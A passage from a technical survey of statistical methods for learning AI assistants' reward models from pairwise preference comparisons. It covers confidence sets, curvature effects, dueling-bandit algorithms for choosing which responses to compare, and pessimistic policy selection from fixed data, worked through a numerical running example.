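But θ̂ minimises the loss, so loss(θ̂) can't exceed loss(θ*). It follows that (γ/2) · ‖Δ‖²_V ≤ −g·Δ. If V is invertible, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side by ‖g‖_V⁻¹ · ‖Δ‖_V. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_V gives

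‖Δ‖_V ≤ (2/γ) · ‖g‖_V⁻¹

The error is therefore small if the gradient at the true weights is small.

The gradient g at θ* is the average of −(y − σ(θ*·x)) · x, where each y − σ(θ*·x) is noise with mean zero and variance at most ¼. The expected value of its squared length, ‖g‖²_V⁻¹, is therefore at most d/(4n), where d is the number of weights. A concentration inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent noise terms strays from its average, implies that this squared length is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

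If some direction has never been tested, V is not invertible. The remedy is to measure lengths with V + λI for a small positive λ, where I is the identity matrix. Since θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B, they are at most 2B apart, so this adds at most 4λB² to the squared error. The complete bound is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(V+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

The values of θ that satisfy this inequality when substituted for θ* form an ellipsoid around θ̂. Without the λ term, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves its width. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% widens it relatively little, because log(1/δ) only rises from 3.0 to 6.9. In a direction that the comparisons don't test, the half-width is at least C·B however large n becomes, so the data don't tighten the limit assumed at the start.

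The proof shows that the constant C exists but doesn't compute it. The bound therefore gives a rate, which tells a designer how the error changes with n, d and γ, but nobody can draw the ellipsoid from it. (The published statement also defines γ with LB where the proof uses 2LB. The proof is right, since two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB.)

### The price of worst-case curvature

The bound's main weakness is its dependence on γ, the smallest slope of the link function over all permitted reward gaps. Since γ = 1/κ, where κ is the curvature constant, the width of the ellipsoid is proportional to κ, and the number of comparisons needed for a given width is proportional to κ².

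| Largest gap permitted | Smallest slope, γ | κ | Comparisons needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 250 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 5.3 million |

These figures depend on the largest gap the designer allows for, and hardly at all on the gaps in the data. In the running example, the estimated gaps are 0.99 and 0.41, where the slopes are 0.20 and 0.24. If the designer allows for gaps of up to 5, the bound replaces both slopes with 0.0066. Even with C equal to 1, the half-widths would be 34 for completeness and 106 for brevity. Intervals this wide are useless, because limiting the gaps to 5 already confines both weights to between −5 and 5.

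A large κ is normal in applications. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), κ is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the most lopsided probability the model permits. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of online advertising, where a user might click one time in a thousand and κ is about 1,000. κ is also large for preference data whenever one answer is plainly wrong.

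### Weighting each comparison by its own curvature

The worst-case argument is too pessimistic because it combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible slope, and no comparison has both. The variance of a comparison's result is p(1 − p), which equals the slope σ′ at that gap, so lopsided comparisons, which contain little information, are also less noisy.

With n comparisons of a single pair whose features differ by one point, the summed gradient has a standard deviation of √(nσ′) and the curvature is nσ′, so the error in the weight is about 1/√(nσ′). At a gap of 5, this error is 12/√n, while the worst-case argument, which uses a variance of ¼ and a slope of 0.0066, gives 75/√n. At a gap of 10, the two figures are 148/√n and 11,000/√n. Saturation therefore increases the error in proportion to √κ rather than κ.

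Jun and colleagues turn this into an interval for pairs chosen in advance. For one direction x, the error in x·θ̂ is at most 5.2 · ‖x‖_H⁻¹ · √log(2(2 + m)/δ), where H is the Hessian at the estimate and m is the number of distinct feature differences in the data. The interval has the same form as the large-sample one, and its width does not include κ or d. It applies only when there is enough data in every tested direction. In the running example, the team would need about 35 brevity comparisons if the true weights equalled the estimates, but it has ten. If the interval did apply, the multiplier on ‖x‖_H⁻¹ would be about 12, compared with 1.96 in the large-sample interval.

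Faury and colleagues handle adaptive choices at all sample sizes. Leaving out a ridge term, their set contains every θ for which

‖ Σ σ(θ·x)·x − Σ y·x ‖_H(θ)⁻¹ ≤ radius

Here Σ is a sum over comparisons and H(θ) is the Hessian computed at the candidate θ. The formula measures the difference between the wins that θ predicts and the wins that occurred, in standard deviations of the noise that θ predicts. For example, a completeness weight of zero predicts 50 wins in 100 with a standard deviation of 5, so the observed 73 wins are 4.6 standard deviations away. A brevity weight of zero predicts 5 wins in 10, and the observed 6 are 0.6 standard deviations away.

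The method requires a known limit on the length of θ, and its guaranteed radius is large. With a limit of 5, the radius in the running example is about 17 even at the best ridge setting, so the set includes a completeness weight of zero despite strong evidence against it. The set is also awkward to compute with because H(θ) changes from one candidate to the next, so the set is not an ellipsoid. If the estimate exceeds the length limit, the method has to solve a non-convex optimisation problem to bring it within the limit, though Faury and colleagues report that this is rarely necessary.

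Fixing the Hessian at the estimate gives an ellipsoid again, which is far easier to use. In *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025) prove a version that replaces the number of features with an information measure, ½ log det(I + Λ/ρ), where Λ is the sum of x xᵀ and ρ is the ridge penalty. This measure can be small even for a long embedding if the compared responses differ in only a few directions. The result also covers feedback between 0 and 1, such as the share of a panel that preferred the first answer. For now, though, the theorem is useful for its rate rather than its radius, which exceeds 1,280 with a length limit of 5, compared with 2.45 for the large-sample ellipse.

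Several of these papers study a single option that gets a yes or a no, such as an advertisement that a user clicks or ignores. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, show that duels reduce to the same problem if a pair of responses replaces the single option. With linear rewards, this means using the feature difference x as the option's features and adjusting the length limits, since a difference can be twice as long as either feature vector. Their confidence sequence also covers rewards that are smooth but not linear in the features, though its radius still contains √κ.

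### Keeping every weight vector that fits nearly as well

Another way to avoid κ is to use the likelihood itself. The set contains every θ whose log-likelihood is within some threshold β of the log-likelihood at the estimate. There is no need to approximate the curvature, because the likelihood already falls more steeply where the data are more informative.

This works even where the ellipse fails. If the briefer response had won all ten comparisons, the likelihood would have no maximum, but it could never exceed 1. A threshold of 3.0, which corresponds to the 95% ellipse, would keep every brevity weight above 1.05, with no upper limit. That set is sensible for ten wins out of ten, although the large-sample theory behind 3.0 is unreliable here.

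To find a threshold with a real guarantee, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the result of each comparison. The odds are fair under the true weights θ*, but the gambler decides how much to stake by assuming some other weights θ. The gambler's wealth after n comparisons is then the likelihood ratio

probability of the results under θ / probability of the results under θ*

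Because the odds are fair, the gambler's expected wealth after the next comparison equals the present wealth. This is true whichever pair the learner picks next, and however it used earlier results to pick it. A process with this property is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

The gambler can also divide the starting money among all possible θ according to a prior distribution. The total wealth is still a martingale, and it equals the average likelihood under the prior divided by the likelihood of θ*. So with probability at least 95%, the average likelihood stays below 20 times the likelihood of θ* at every sample size. Keeping every θ whose likelihood is more than 1/20 of the average therefore gives a valid 95% confidence sequence. The proof doesn't use κ or require independence between pairs.

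The average is an integral over all θ, which can be hard to compute. Clerico and colleagues replace it with an explicit bound. For a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation s, the threshold is

β = ‖θ̂‖²/(2s²) + ½ · log det(I + s²Λ/4) + log(1/δ)

where θ̂ is the ridge estimate with penalty λ = 1/s². The first term grows if the estimate is far from where the prior put most of its weight. The determinant measures how much the data have narrowed down the weights, and it makes β grow roughly like (d/2)·log n. The designer has to choose s before seeing the data, but doesn't need to know a limit on the length of θ*.

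In the running example Λ = diag(100, 10). With s = 1 the ridge estimate is (0.95, 0.29), and the threshold is

β = 0.49 + ½ · log(26 × 3.5) + 3.00 = 5.74

The set contains all weights under which the results are at most about 310 times less probable than under the ridge estimate. For the large-sample ellipse, the factor is about 20, relative to the maximum likelihood estimate. A guarantee that holds at every sample size therefore makes the set only about 40% wider here. The choice of s matters little, since doubling it raises β only to 6.6. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, β would rise to about 8, and the set would become 2.7 times narrower instead of the usual 3.2.

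The constants have improved quickly. Lee, Yun and Jun credit Abeille and colleagues (2021) with the first convex set of this type for logistic bandits. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) then gave a threshold with every constant stated, which comes to about 120 in the running example with a length limit of 5. Later that year, *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) reduced this to about 20.

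The later proof is an instance of the gambling argument with a uniform prior over all vectors within the length limit. It uses a copy of that region, shrunk by a factor c and moved next to the estimate. The copy holds a fraction c^d of the gambler's starting money, which adds d · log(1/c) to the threshold. Every θ in the copy is close to the estimate, so it fits the data almost as well as the estimate does. A smaller c improves the fit but leaves less money in the copy, and with the best choice of c the threshold grows only logarithmically with the length limit.

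If all the comparisons were chosen without regard to the results, the threshold need not grow with n. Clerico and colleagues prove that d · log(1 + κ/2) + 2 · log(1/δ) is enough at a single sample size, provided no gap exceeds the limit used to define κ. Although κ appears only inside a logarithm, the threshold is still 14.7 in two dimensions for gaps of up to 5. In the running example, this set would become smaller than the one valid at all sample sizes simultaneously only after several hundred thousand comparisons.

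Likelihood sets are convex because the negative log-likelihood is convex, but their boundaries have no simple formula. The learner therefore has to solve two convex optimisation problems per response to find the highest and lowest reward the set allows. This is manageable for a few candidate responses but slow for thousands. Finding only an approximate θ̂ does little harm to a likelihood set, whereas an ellipsoid centred on that estimate may lose its guarantee. The approximate θ̂ has a log-likelihood below the maximum, so the same threshold gives a slightly larger likelihood set that keeps its guarantee.

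Lee, Yun and Jun's unified paper also derives an ellipsoid from its likelihood set, so that a single matrix calculation gives the range for any response. The ellipsoid is somewhat less accurate than the likelihood set. With a length limit of 5, its multiplier in the running example is 15.5, about six times that of the large-sample ellipse. In simulations with two weights and 10,000 rounds, the likelihood set itself looked much like an ellipse by the end, because with that much data the set is small and the loss is nearly quadratic close to its minimum.

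### Comparison with a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian multiplies a prior distribution over θ by the likelihood, then rescales the result to have a total probability of 1. This gives the posterior distribution. For logistic data the posterior has no simple form, so a common shortcut is the Laplace approximation. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak, and uses the inverse of the Hessian at that peak as the covariance. The method needs one fit and one d-by-d matrix. The earlier formula for the ellipse then gives the range for any response.

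With a flat prior, the Laplace approximation gives exactly the large-sample ellipse. With a standard normal prior, the posterior peak moves to the ridge estimate (0.95, 0.29), and the Hessian becomes diag(21.1, 3.4). The reward of B is then 0.90 ± 1.99, a narrower range than the 1.11 ± 2.39 under the flat prior, because the normal prior adds information, mostly about brevity, where there are few data.

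A 95% Bayesian region contains θ with probability 95%, given the data and the prior. Unlike a 95% confidence set, it isn't guaranteed to contain the truth 95% of the time for every possible θ*. If the true brevity weight were 4, for instance, a standard normal prior would pull the estimate far towards zero, and ten comparisons would be too few to correct it.

The posterior is nevertheless closely related to the gambler's wealth. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood of θ divided by the average likelihood equals the posterior density at θ divided by the prior density. The set from the gambling argument therefore contains every θ whose posterior density is at least 1/20 of its prior density. By switching to this cutoff, a Bayesian can use the same posterior to obtain a guarantee for all sample sizes and every θ*. The set is valid whatever the prior, though the prior affects its size.

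The Laplace approximation also estimates the average likelihood with little computation. In the running example it gives a threshold of 5.63, close to the proven 5.74. Using the approximate value gives up the strict guarantee, but the small difference suggests that the bound Clerico and colleagues use is only slightly loose.

| Set, 95% | Completeness weight | Brevity weight | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
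| Large-sample ellipse | 0.44 to 1.55 | −1.17 to 1.99 | −1.28 to 3.49 |
| Laplace approximation, standard normal prior | 0.41 to 1.48 | −1.03 to 1.61 | −1.09 to 2.90 |
| Likelihood set of Clerico and colleagues, s = 1 | 0.26 to 1.82 | −1.84 to 3.01 | −2.28 to 5.02 |

We can conclude from all three sets that raters value completeness, but not whether they value brevity. The likelihood set's extra width protects against small-sample error when a fixed dataset is analysed once. If the learner chooses its own comparisons, the likelihood set is the only one in the table with a proof of validity.

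## Choosing which responses to compare while the system is in use

An assistant that learns from its own users has to show them answers whose quality is uncertain, and some of those answers will be bad. The learning algorithm therefore has to weigh the information gained from a comparison against the quality of the answers the user receives, whereas a labelling project with paid raters can choose pairs purely to learn. The confidence set helps with this tradeoff because it shows which responses could still be the best and which differences in reward are still uncertain.

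### Counting one answer or both

The regret defined earlier is an average over the two responses shown, so its usual name is average regret. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, set it beside weak regret, which counts only the better of the two:

weak regret = r(best) − the larger of the two rewards

Suppose the estimated rewards in the running example are correct, so B has a reward of 1.11, A has a reward of 0.99, and C, which is neither complete nor brief, has a reward of 0. Showing B with C then gives an average regret of 0.55 and a weak regret of 0.

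Weak regret suits an interface where the user glances at two drafts, takes the better one and loses nothing by seeing the other. It assumes that the user always takes the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user facing a reward gap g takes the worse response with probability σ(−g), which adds g·σ(−g) to the expected loss. This addition is never more than 0.28, because users seldom choose the worse response when the gap is large. Average regret is more suitable for the many requests where the answers take time to read, or where a false answer can mislead a user who can't tell that it is false.

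Aiming only for low weak regret would not make the problem much easier. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so any upper bound on an algorithm's average regret also limits its weak regret. Bengs and colleagues proved a lower bound on weak regret, an amount that every algorithm must incur on at least some problems. This bound is of order √(dT), the same order as the lower bound Saha had proved for average regret.

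Regret measured in win probabilities also grows at the same rate as average regret measured in rewards. Saha shows that the first is between about 9% and 50% of the second if θ and all the feature vectors have length at most 1.

### One algorithm in full

Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair or MaxInP, starts by showing random pairs until their feature differences span every direction. In each later round it receives a prompt with a set of candidate responses and does the following:

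1. Fit the weights θ̂ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every response that could still be the best. A response stays if, against each rival, the highest reward gap that the confidence set allows is at least zero.
3. Among the responses kept, show the two whose reward gap is most uncertain.
4. Record the winner and add x xᵀ to the matrix Λ, where x is the feature difference of the pair.

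The uncertainty in step 3 is the width of the pair, √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x). The error in the estimated gap is at most this width times the radius of the confidence set. The candidates can differ between prompts because the weights carry over from one to the next.

For the running example we can use the large-sample ellipse, with the Hessian H in place of Λ and a radius of 2.45. A real system would need one of the wider confidence sequences, since it chooses its own pairs. The gap between C and A is −0.99 ± 0.55, so C can't be the best and the learner drops it. The gap between B and A is 0.11 ± 2.39, so both stay, and they are the only pair left to show.

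One comparison of A with B narrows the uncertainty in their gap from ±2.39 to about ±2.15, and ten narrow it to about ±1.30. One more comparison of A with C would leave the uncertainty in their gap at ±0.55, because raters have already made 100 comparisons about completeness.

If B is better by 0.11, the learner needs around 2,000 comparisons to be sure of it, but each adds only 0.055 to the average regret. If B's reward is −1.28, the lowest value the ellipse allows, each comparison adds more than 1. But then users prefer A nine times in ten, and the learner can usually drop B after roughly 15 rounds. Total regret stays down because the learner needs few comparisons to rule out a much worse response. Once a single response remains, the assistant can show it alone.

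### Why regret grows as d√T

Suppose the true weights are in the confidence set, so the best response always survives step 2. Take either of the responses shown. It also survived, so its estimated reward is below that of the best response by at most radius × width, where the width is that of the pair formed by the two. The estimated gap is itself wrong by at most radius × width. The true loss is therefore at most twice this product. Step 3 shows the widest pair among the survivors, which gives

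average regret in one round ≤ 2 × radius × width of the pair shown

The last step is to add up the widths. With one feature and pairs that differ by one point, the width after n comparisons is 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n over T rounds is about 2√T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 200. With d features, each tested in its own T/d rounds, the total is d × 2√(T/d) = 2√(dT). Saha's lemma covers pairs that mix the features in any way, but its bound is larger by a logarithmic factor.

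The radius is of order κ√d, because the confidence set has to hold in d directions at once. Multiplying it by √(dT) gives regret of order κd√T. With four times as many users, the total regret roughly doubles and the average regret per user falls by about half.

Saha's proof relies on the random opening phase to make Λ invertible. It also assumes that each round's candidates are drawn independently from one distribution, but real prompts change with the news and the time of day. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) removes both requirements by adding a ridge penalty to the fit.

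### When there are only a few candidates

Saha's other algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel (Sta′D), has regret of order √(dT log K), where K is the number of candidates in each round. For an embedding with 4,096 entries and eight candidates, this is about 44 times smaller than d√T.

The saving comes from estimating fewer quantities, since eight candidates have only 28 reward gaps between them. If the errors are normally distributed and the pairs are fixed in advance, a multiplier of about 3.1 covers all 28 gaps at the 95% level, whereas covering every direction of the embedding takes about 65. The smaller multiplier is valid only if the results did not influence which pairs the learner chose. Sta′D preserves this independence by sorting its comparisons into stages and fitting the weights separately in each. Within a stage, it shows any pair whose gap is not yet estimated accurately enough.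 When none remain, it drops the responses that have clearly lost and moves to a stage with a stricter standard. Once all the gaps are known to within 1/√T, it shows the response with the highest estimated reward and that response's strongest challenger.

This is consistent with the d√T results, because K can be very large. Suppose a response can have or lack each of d features, and each feature's weight is either +1/√T or −1/√T. Even T comparisons leave an error of about 2/√T in each weight, so the learner can't reliably tell whether a weight is positive or negative. It gets the sign wrong for a fixed share of the weights and loses on the order of d/√T per round, or d√T in total. There are K = 2^d possible responses, so log K is proportional to d and √(dT log K) is also of order d√T.

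Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, reconcile the rates in this way. They also prove a lower bound of d√T on regret when the candidates' feature vectors fill a ball. An assistant that could show any text is close to this case. An assistant that samples eight answers and shows two of them is close to the case with few candidates, but its regret is then measured only against the best of the eight.

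In Saha's simulations, the simpler algorithm, MaxInP, frequently did better than Sta′D, but it fell behind as the number of features grew in tests with 80 candidates and 1,500 rounds. Showing more than two responses and recording only the favourite doesn't improve the rate, because Saha's lower bound of √(dT) holds for any number of responses shown.

### Other ways to choose the pair

MaxInP's weakness is that step 3 does not use the estimated rewards. It will choose two mediocre responses that have not yet been eliminated over two good ones if the difference in reward between the mediocre two is more uncertain.

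Optimistic algorithms rank each option by the highest reward the confidence set allows. In the running example, this is 1.55 for A and 3.49 for B, so an optimistic learner shows B. Users benefit if B's reward is that high, and otherwise the comparisons soon lower that upper value. But in a duel, choosing both responses this way would compare B with itself, which reveals nothing. Dueling algorithms therefore choose one response as a target and choose the other based on it.

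CoLSTIM, an algorithm by Bengs and colleagues, adds random noise to each response's estimated reward, in proportion to that estimate's uncertainty, and picks the response with the highest total. It then compares that response with the one that could plausibly be better by the largest margin. If it picks B first, A could be better by up to −0.11 + 2.39 = 2.28 and C by up to 1.28, so it compares B with A. CoLSTIM doesn't have to check every pair of candidates to decide which to drop, and it also works with other models of choice, such as Thurstone's, where the rater's errors follow a normal distribution.

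Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of upper limits. The learner draws a weight vector from the posterior distribution and chooses the response that scores highest under it, so it tries each response about as often as that response is likely to be the best. Li and colleagues draw two vectors independently and show the highest-scoring response under each. In the running example, using the Laplace approximation with a flat prior, B scores highest in about 55% of draws and A in nearly all the rest. The two appear together in about half of all rounds, and in the other half both draws give the same response.

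Their version also makes the draws more optimistic by favouring weight vectors under which some response would clearly beat the one shown alongside. The proof uses this "feel-good" term, but the method performed well in simulations without it. The main advantage of drawing weight vectors is that finding the best response under one of them is an ordinary maximisation, which is feasible even with infinitely many candidates.

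Di and colleagues try to gain from consistent raters. Their algorithm, VACDB, sorts comparisons into layers as Sta′D does, but sets each layer's radius from the estimated variance of the results. The main term of its regret is

κ · d · √(sum of the variances of the comparisons)

If raters never chose at random, regret would be of order d however long the system ran. The gain is smaller under the Bradley–Terry model, where the variance of a comparison equals the slope σ′, which is at least 1/κ. The variance therefore can't be zero if κ is finite, and the bound is at least d√(κT), which improves on κd√T by a factor of at most √κ.

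MaxMinLCB, by Pásztor and colleagues, chooses both responses together as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader picks the response whose lowest plausible chance of winning against any rival is highest, and the follower picks the rival that gives that lowest chance. In the running example, A could have as little as a 7.6% chance against B, and B as little as a 9.3% chance against A, so the leader picks B and the follower picks A. MaxMinLCB uses their confidence sequence, so it isn't limited to linear rewards, and its guarantee holds at every horizon T. Finding the exact solution to this kind of game is hard when there are many candidates.

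| Algorithm | Pair shown | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Most uncertain pair among responses that could be best | d√T |
| Sta′D | Uncertain pairs, in stages of rising accuracy | √(dT log K) |
| CoLSTIM | Randomly perturbed favourite and its toughest competitor | d√T |
| Thompson sampling | Favourites of two random draws | d√T |
| VACDB | Uncertain pairs, in layers that reflect the variance | d√(sum of variances) |
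| MaxMinLCB | Leader and follower | γ√T, where γ is about d·log T for linear rewards |

The table leaves out logarithms and constants, including κ. The worst cases it describes differ little between methods, so experiments are more useful for choosing one. Pásztor and colleagues tested six selection rules with the same confidence sets on Yelp data, recommending restaurants to 20 users from a set of 275, each described by 32 features. After 2,000 rounds, MaxMinLCB had a regret of 175, measured in win probabilities, while MaxInP had the highest of the six, at 409. MultiSBM, a simpler rule that takes its target from its own recent choices, had a regret of 199 and beat MaxMinLCB on four of seven artificial test functions.

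In simulations with 32 candidates, Di and colleagues found that VACDB had the lowest regret, with CoLSTIM slightly ahead of MaxInP. Li and colleagues found that Thompson sampling beat both CoLSTIM and MaxInP by a wide margin. Each team was testing its own method, and the simulated raters followed the assumed model exactly. The most consistent finding is that MaxInP did poorly, which suggests that at least one of the two responses should be chosen because it looks good. None of these rules accounts for the KL penalty usually added when fine-tuning a language model, which changes how much exploration is worthwhile.

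### SI-CDB: a greedy target and an optimistic comparator

All the bounds in the table omit a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap. For example, Li and colleagues prove a bound for Thompson sampling containing the term 10·e^B·d√T, where B is the limit on the length of θ (not response B). Because the exponential factor multiplies √T, it never becomes negligible however long the system runs.

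For linear rewards, curvature-weighted confidence sets had already removed this factor from the leading term. Zhang and colleagues extended the result in September 2026 to general classes of reward functions with an algorithm called SI-CDB, for saturation-insensitive contextual dueling bandit. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit a reward function r₁ to all earlier comparisons by maximum likelihood.
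2. Choose as the target the response with the highest reward under r₁. This choice is greedy, since it ignores uncertainty.
3. Form a likelihood-based confidence set of reward functions around r₁.
4. Choose a comparator and a reward function r₂ from the set, together, to make the following as large as possible:

 2·r₂(comparator) − r₁(comparator) − 2·r₂(target)

5. Show the target and the comparator, and record the winner.

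The coefficients 2, −1 and −2 look arbitrary, but rearranging the expression makes its purpose clearer. Apart from a term that is the same for every comparator, it equals the comparator's estimated reward plus twice the amount by which r₂ shifts the reward gap in the comparator's favour. For linear rewards and an ellipsoid, the score of a comparator is therefore

estimated reward + 2 × radius × width of its pair with the target

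This has the same form as CoLSTIM's rule for choosing its competitor. In the running example, B is the target. The scores are 0.99 + 2 × 2.39 = 5.77 for A, 4.78 for C, and 1.11 for B, so the learner shows B with A. The matching r₂ gives completeness a weight of 1.06 and brevity a weight of −1.17, which makes A better than B by 2.28.

#### How the regret splits

Zhang and colleagues add the losses of the two responses instead of averaging them, so their regret for one round is

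R = 2·r*(best) − r*(target) − r*(comparator)

where r* is the true reward. Write gap₁, gap₂ and gap* for the reward of the target minus that of the comparator under r₁, r₂ and r*.

If r* is in the confidence set, the learner could have chosen the best response and r* in step 4. The pair it did choose must score at least as high, so

2·r*(best) − r₁(best) − 2·r*(target) ≤ 2·r₂(comparator) − r₁(comparator) − 2·r₂(target)

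Using this to replace 2·r*(best) in the definition of R gives

R ≤ r₁(best) − r₁(comparator) + gap* − 2·gap₂

The target has the highest reward under r₁, so r₁(best) is at most r₁(target), and the first two terms are at most gap₁. Therefore

R ≤ gap₁ + gap* − 2·gap₂ ≤ |gap₁ − gap*| + 2·|gap* − gap₂|

The unknown best response no longer appears. Only two errors remain, both in the estimated reward gap between the two responses the user saw, and the user's choice provides evidence about that gap.

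To check this with numbers, suppose the true weights are 1 for completeness and −0.5 for brevity, which lie within the ellipse. Then A is the best response with a reward of 1, and B's reward is −0.25, so R is 1.25. The gaps are 0.11 under r₁, −1.25 under the true weights and −2.28 under r₂. The errors under r₁ and r₂ are therefore 1.36 and 1.03, and the bound is 1.36 + 2 × 1.03 = 3.42.

#### Why good pairs avoid saturation

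If both responses are nearly as good as the best, they are also nearly as good as each other. The size of gap* can't exceed R, because R adds up how far each response falls below the best. If both errors are at most some small number u, then R and the size of the true gap are at most 3u, and the estimated gaps are at most 4u in size. With u = 0.25, all three gaps are at most 1 in size, so the slope of the logistic curve at each is at least 0.197. The user's choice is then about as informative as a comparison can be, even if some other pair of candidates has a gap of 10.

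This is also an argument against counting the regret of only one response. A learner that always showed the best response next to a terrible one would have no weak regret, but its comparisons would be almost uninformative because of saturation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that controlling the regret of both responses is worthwhile even if only the target matters.

In the remaining rounds, an error exceeds u and the pair may be saturated. The proof bounds the number of these rounds. Both r₁ and r₂ have to fit the earlier comparisons well, and a measure called the localised eluder dimension limits how often a function can do this and still be wrong about the next pair. Saturated comparisons do little to correct such errors, so the bound is exponential in B, but it grows only logarithmically with T.

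#### What the bound is worth

For linear rewards, with feature vectors of length at most 1, gaps can reach 2B. Leaving out logarithms, the regret is at most of order

d√(BT) + d²B² / [σ′(2B)]²

The leading term matches the lower bound of Li and colleagues in its dependence on d and T. An earlier algorithm for linear rewards, RCDB-S, had a leading term of d·B^(3/2)·√T, so SI-CDB also lowers the power of B. The exponential factor now appears only in the other term, which does not grow as √T.

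That other term can still be enormous. With two features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term exceeds it only after about 33,000 rounds if reward gaps can reach 2, and after about 32 billion if they can reach 5. Actual regret may be far lower, since the proof allows for the worst case throughout. But when reward gaps are large, the theorem guarantees very little for any realistic number of users. Designers will probably find the argument behind the theorem more useful, which is that showing pairs of good responses adds little regret and still provides useful information.

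SI-CDB also requires a lot of computation. Every round requires a new fit to all earlier comparisons, followed by a joint search over the candidates and the confidence set. With linear rewards and an ellipsoidal confidence set, the joint search is unnecessary because each candidate can be scored with a single matrix calculation. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues suggest starting each fit from the previous one, training on a sample of the earlier comparisons, and alternating between improving the comparator and improving r₂. Their proof assumes exact optimisation, so it doesn't cover these shortcuts, and the paper contains no experiments testing them.

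## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Once labelling has ended, the learner can't collect more comparisons to reduce its uncertainty about a response. Optimism no longer helps, because no later comparison will correct an overrated response, and the assistant will keep giving the bad answer. The policy is now judged by its loss, which is how far its expected reward falls below that of the best policy, rather than by regret.

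### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

The obvious rule is the greedy one, which fits the weights and gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because a response can rank first either by being good or because chance errors in the data raised its estimate. If ten equally good responses have estimates with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average.

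Uneven data make this worse, because the largest errors occur where observations are fewest. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two arms and numerical rewards. The good arm has a mean reward of 1 and N − 1 observations, while the bad arm has a mean of 0 and one observation, with noise of standard deviation 1. As N grows, the estimate for the good arm approaches 1, but the bad arm's single observation exceeds 1 about 16% of the time. The greedy rule's expected loss therefore never falls below about 0.16. If the learner first subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, it chooses the bad arm only when that arm's observation exceeds about 3, which happens in roughly one in 700 datasets.

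Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated a similar case with three arms, where the worst arm had the noisiest estimate. A policy based on the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking an arm at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also took the variances into account. The size of the improvement depends on the noise levels they chose, but they prove that, under their noise model, using the variances never raises this risk.

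### One unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues prove that greedy choice can fail with preference data too, no matter how many comparisons there are. Their example has one prompt, four responses and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights sum to zero.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
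| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Responses a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ is the only evidence about the first weight. As the section on fitting explained, the worse response wins it 27% of the time, and the estimate of that weight then comes out positive. This puts a₁ and a₂ ahead of the other two. The greedy policy picks one of them and loses at least 1 compared with a₄, so its expected loss stays at about 0.27 no matter how large n is. (The theorem states a more cautious 0.1.)

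A pessimistic learner ranks responses by the lowest reward that the confidence set allows. With a likelihood threshold of 3.0, a single upset rules out only values of the first weight below −2.9, so a₁ and a₂ both have very low lower bounds. The learner therefore chooses between a₃, whose reward is always zero, and a₄, whose reward equals the second weight. While the confidence set still includes negative values for that weight, the learner chooses a₃ and loses 0.1. After several thousand comparisons, the lower bound for a₄ is usually above zero, so the learner chooses a₄ and the loss disappears. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

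The learner can safely choose a₄ even though no rater saw it, because the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ measured a₄'s only feature.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Write φ̄(π) for the average feature vector of the responses that a policy π gives, taken over all prompts. Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected reward is θ·φ̄(π), so the learner can treat a whole policy as if it were a single response. As before, V is the average of x xᵀ over the comparisons. Let M = V + λI, and let v be a fixed reference vector, which may be zero. The algorithm has four steps:

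1. Fit θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, within the length limit B.
2. Form the ellipsoid of all θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_M ≤ radius.
3. For each policy, find the lowest value of θ·(φ̄(π) − v) over the ellipsoid.
4. Adopt the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Step 3 needs no search. With u = φ̄(π) − v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that θ·u can't fall below θ̂·u by more than radius × ‖u‖_M⁻¹, and one point on the ellipsoid's surface reaches this limit. The lower bound is therefore

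L(π) = θ̂·u − radius · ‖u‖_M⁻¹

The second term is a penalty for relying on directions that the comparisons rarely tested. (The formula ignores the length limit on θ, which could only raise the bound.)

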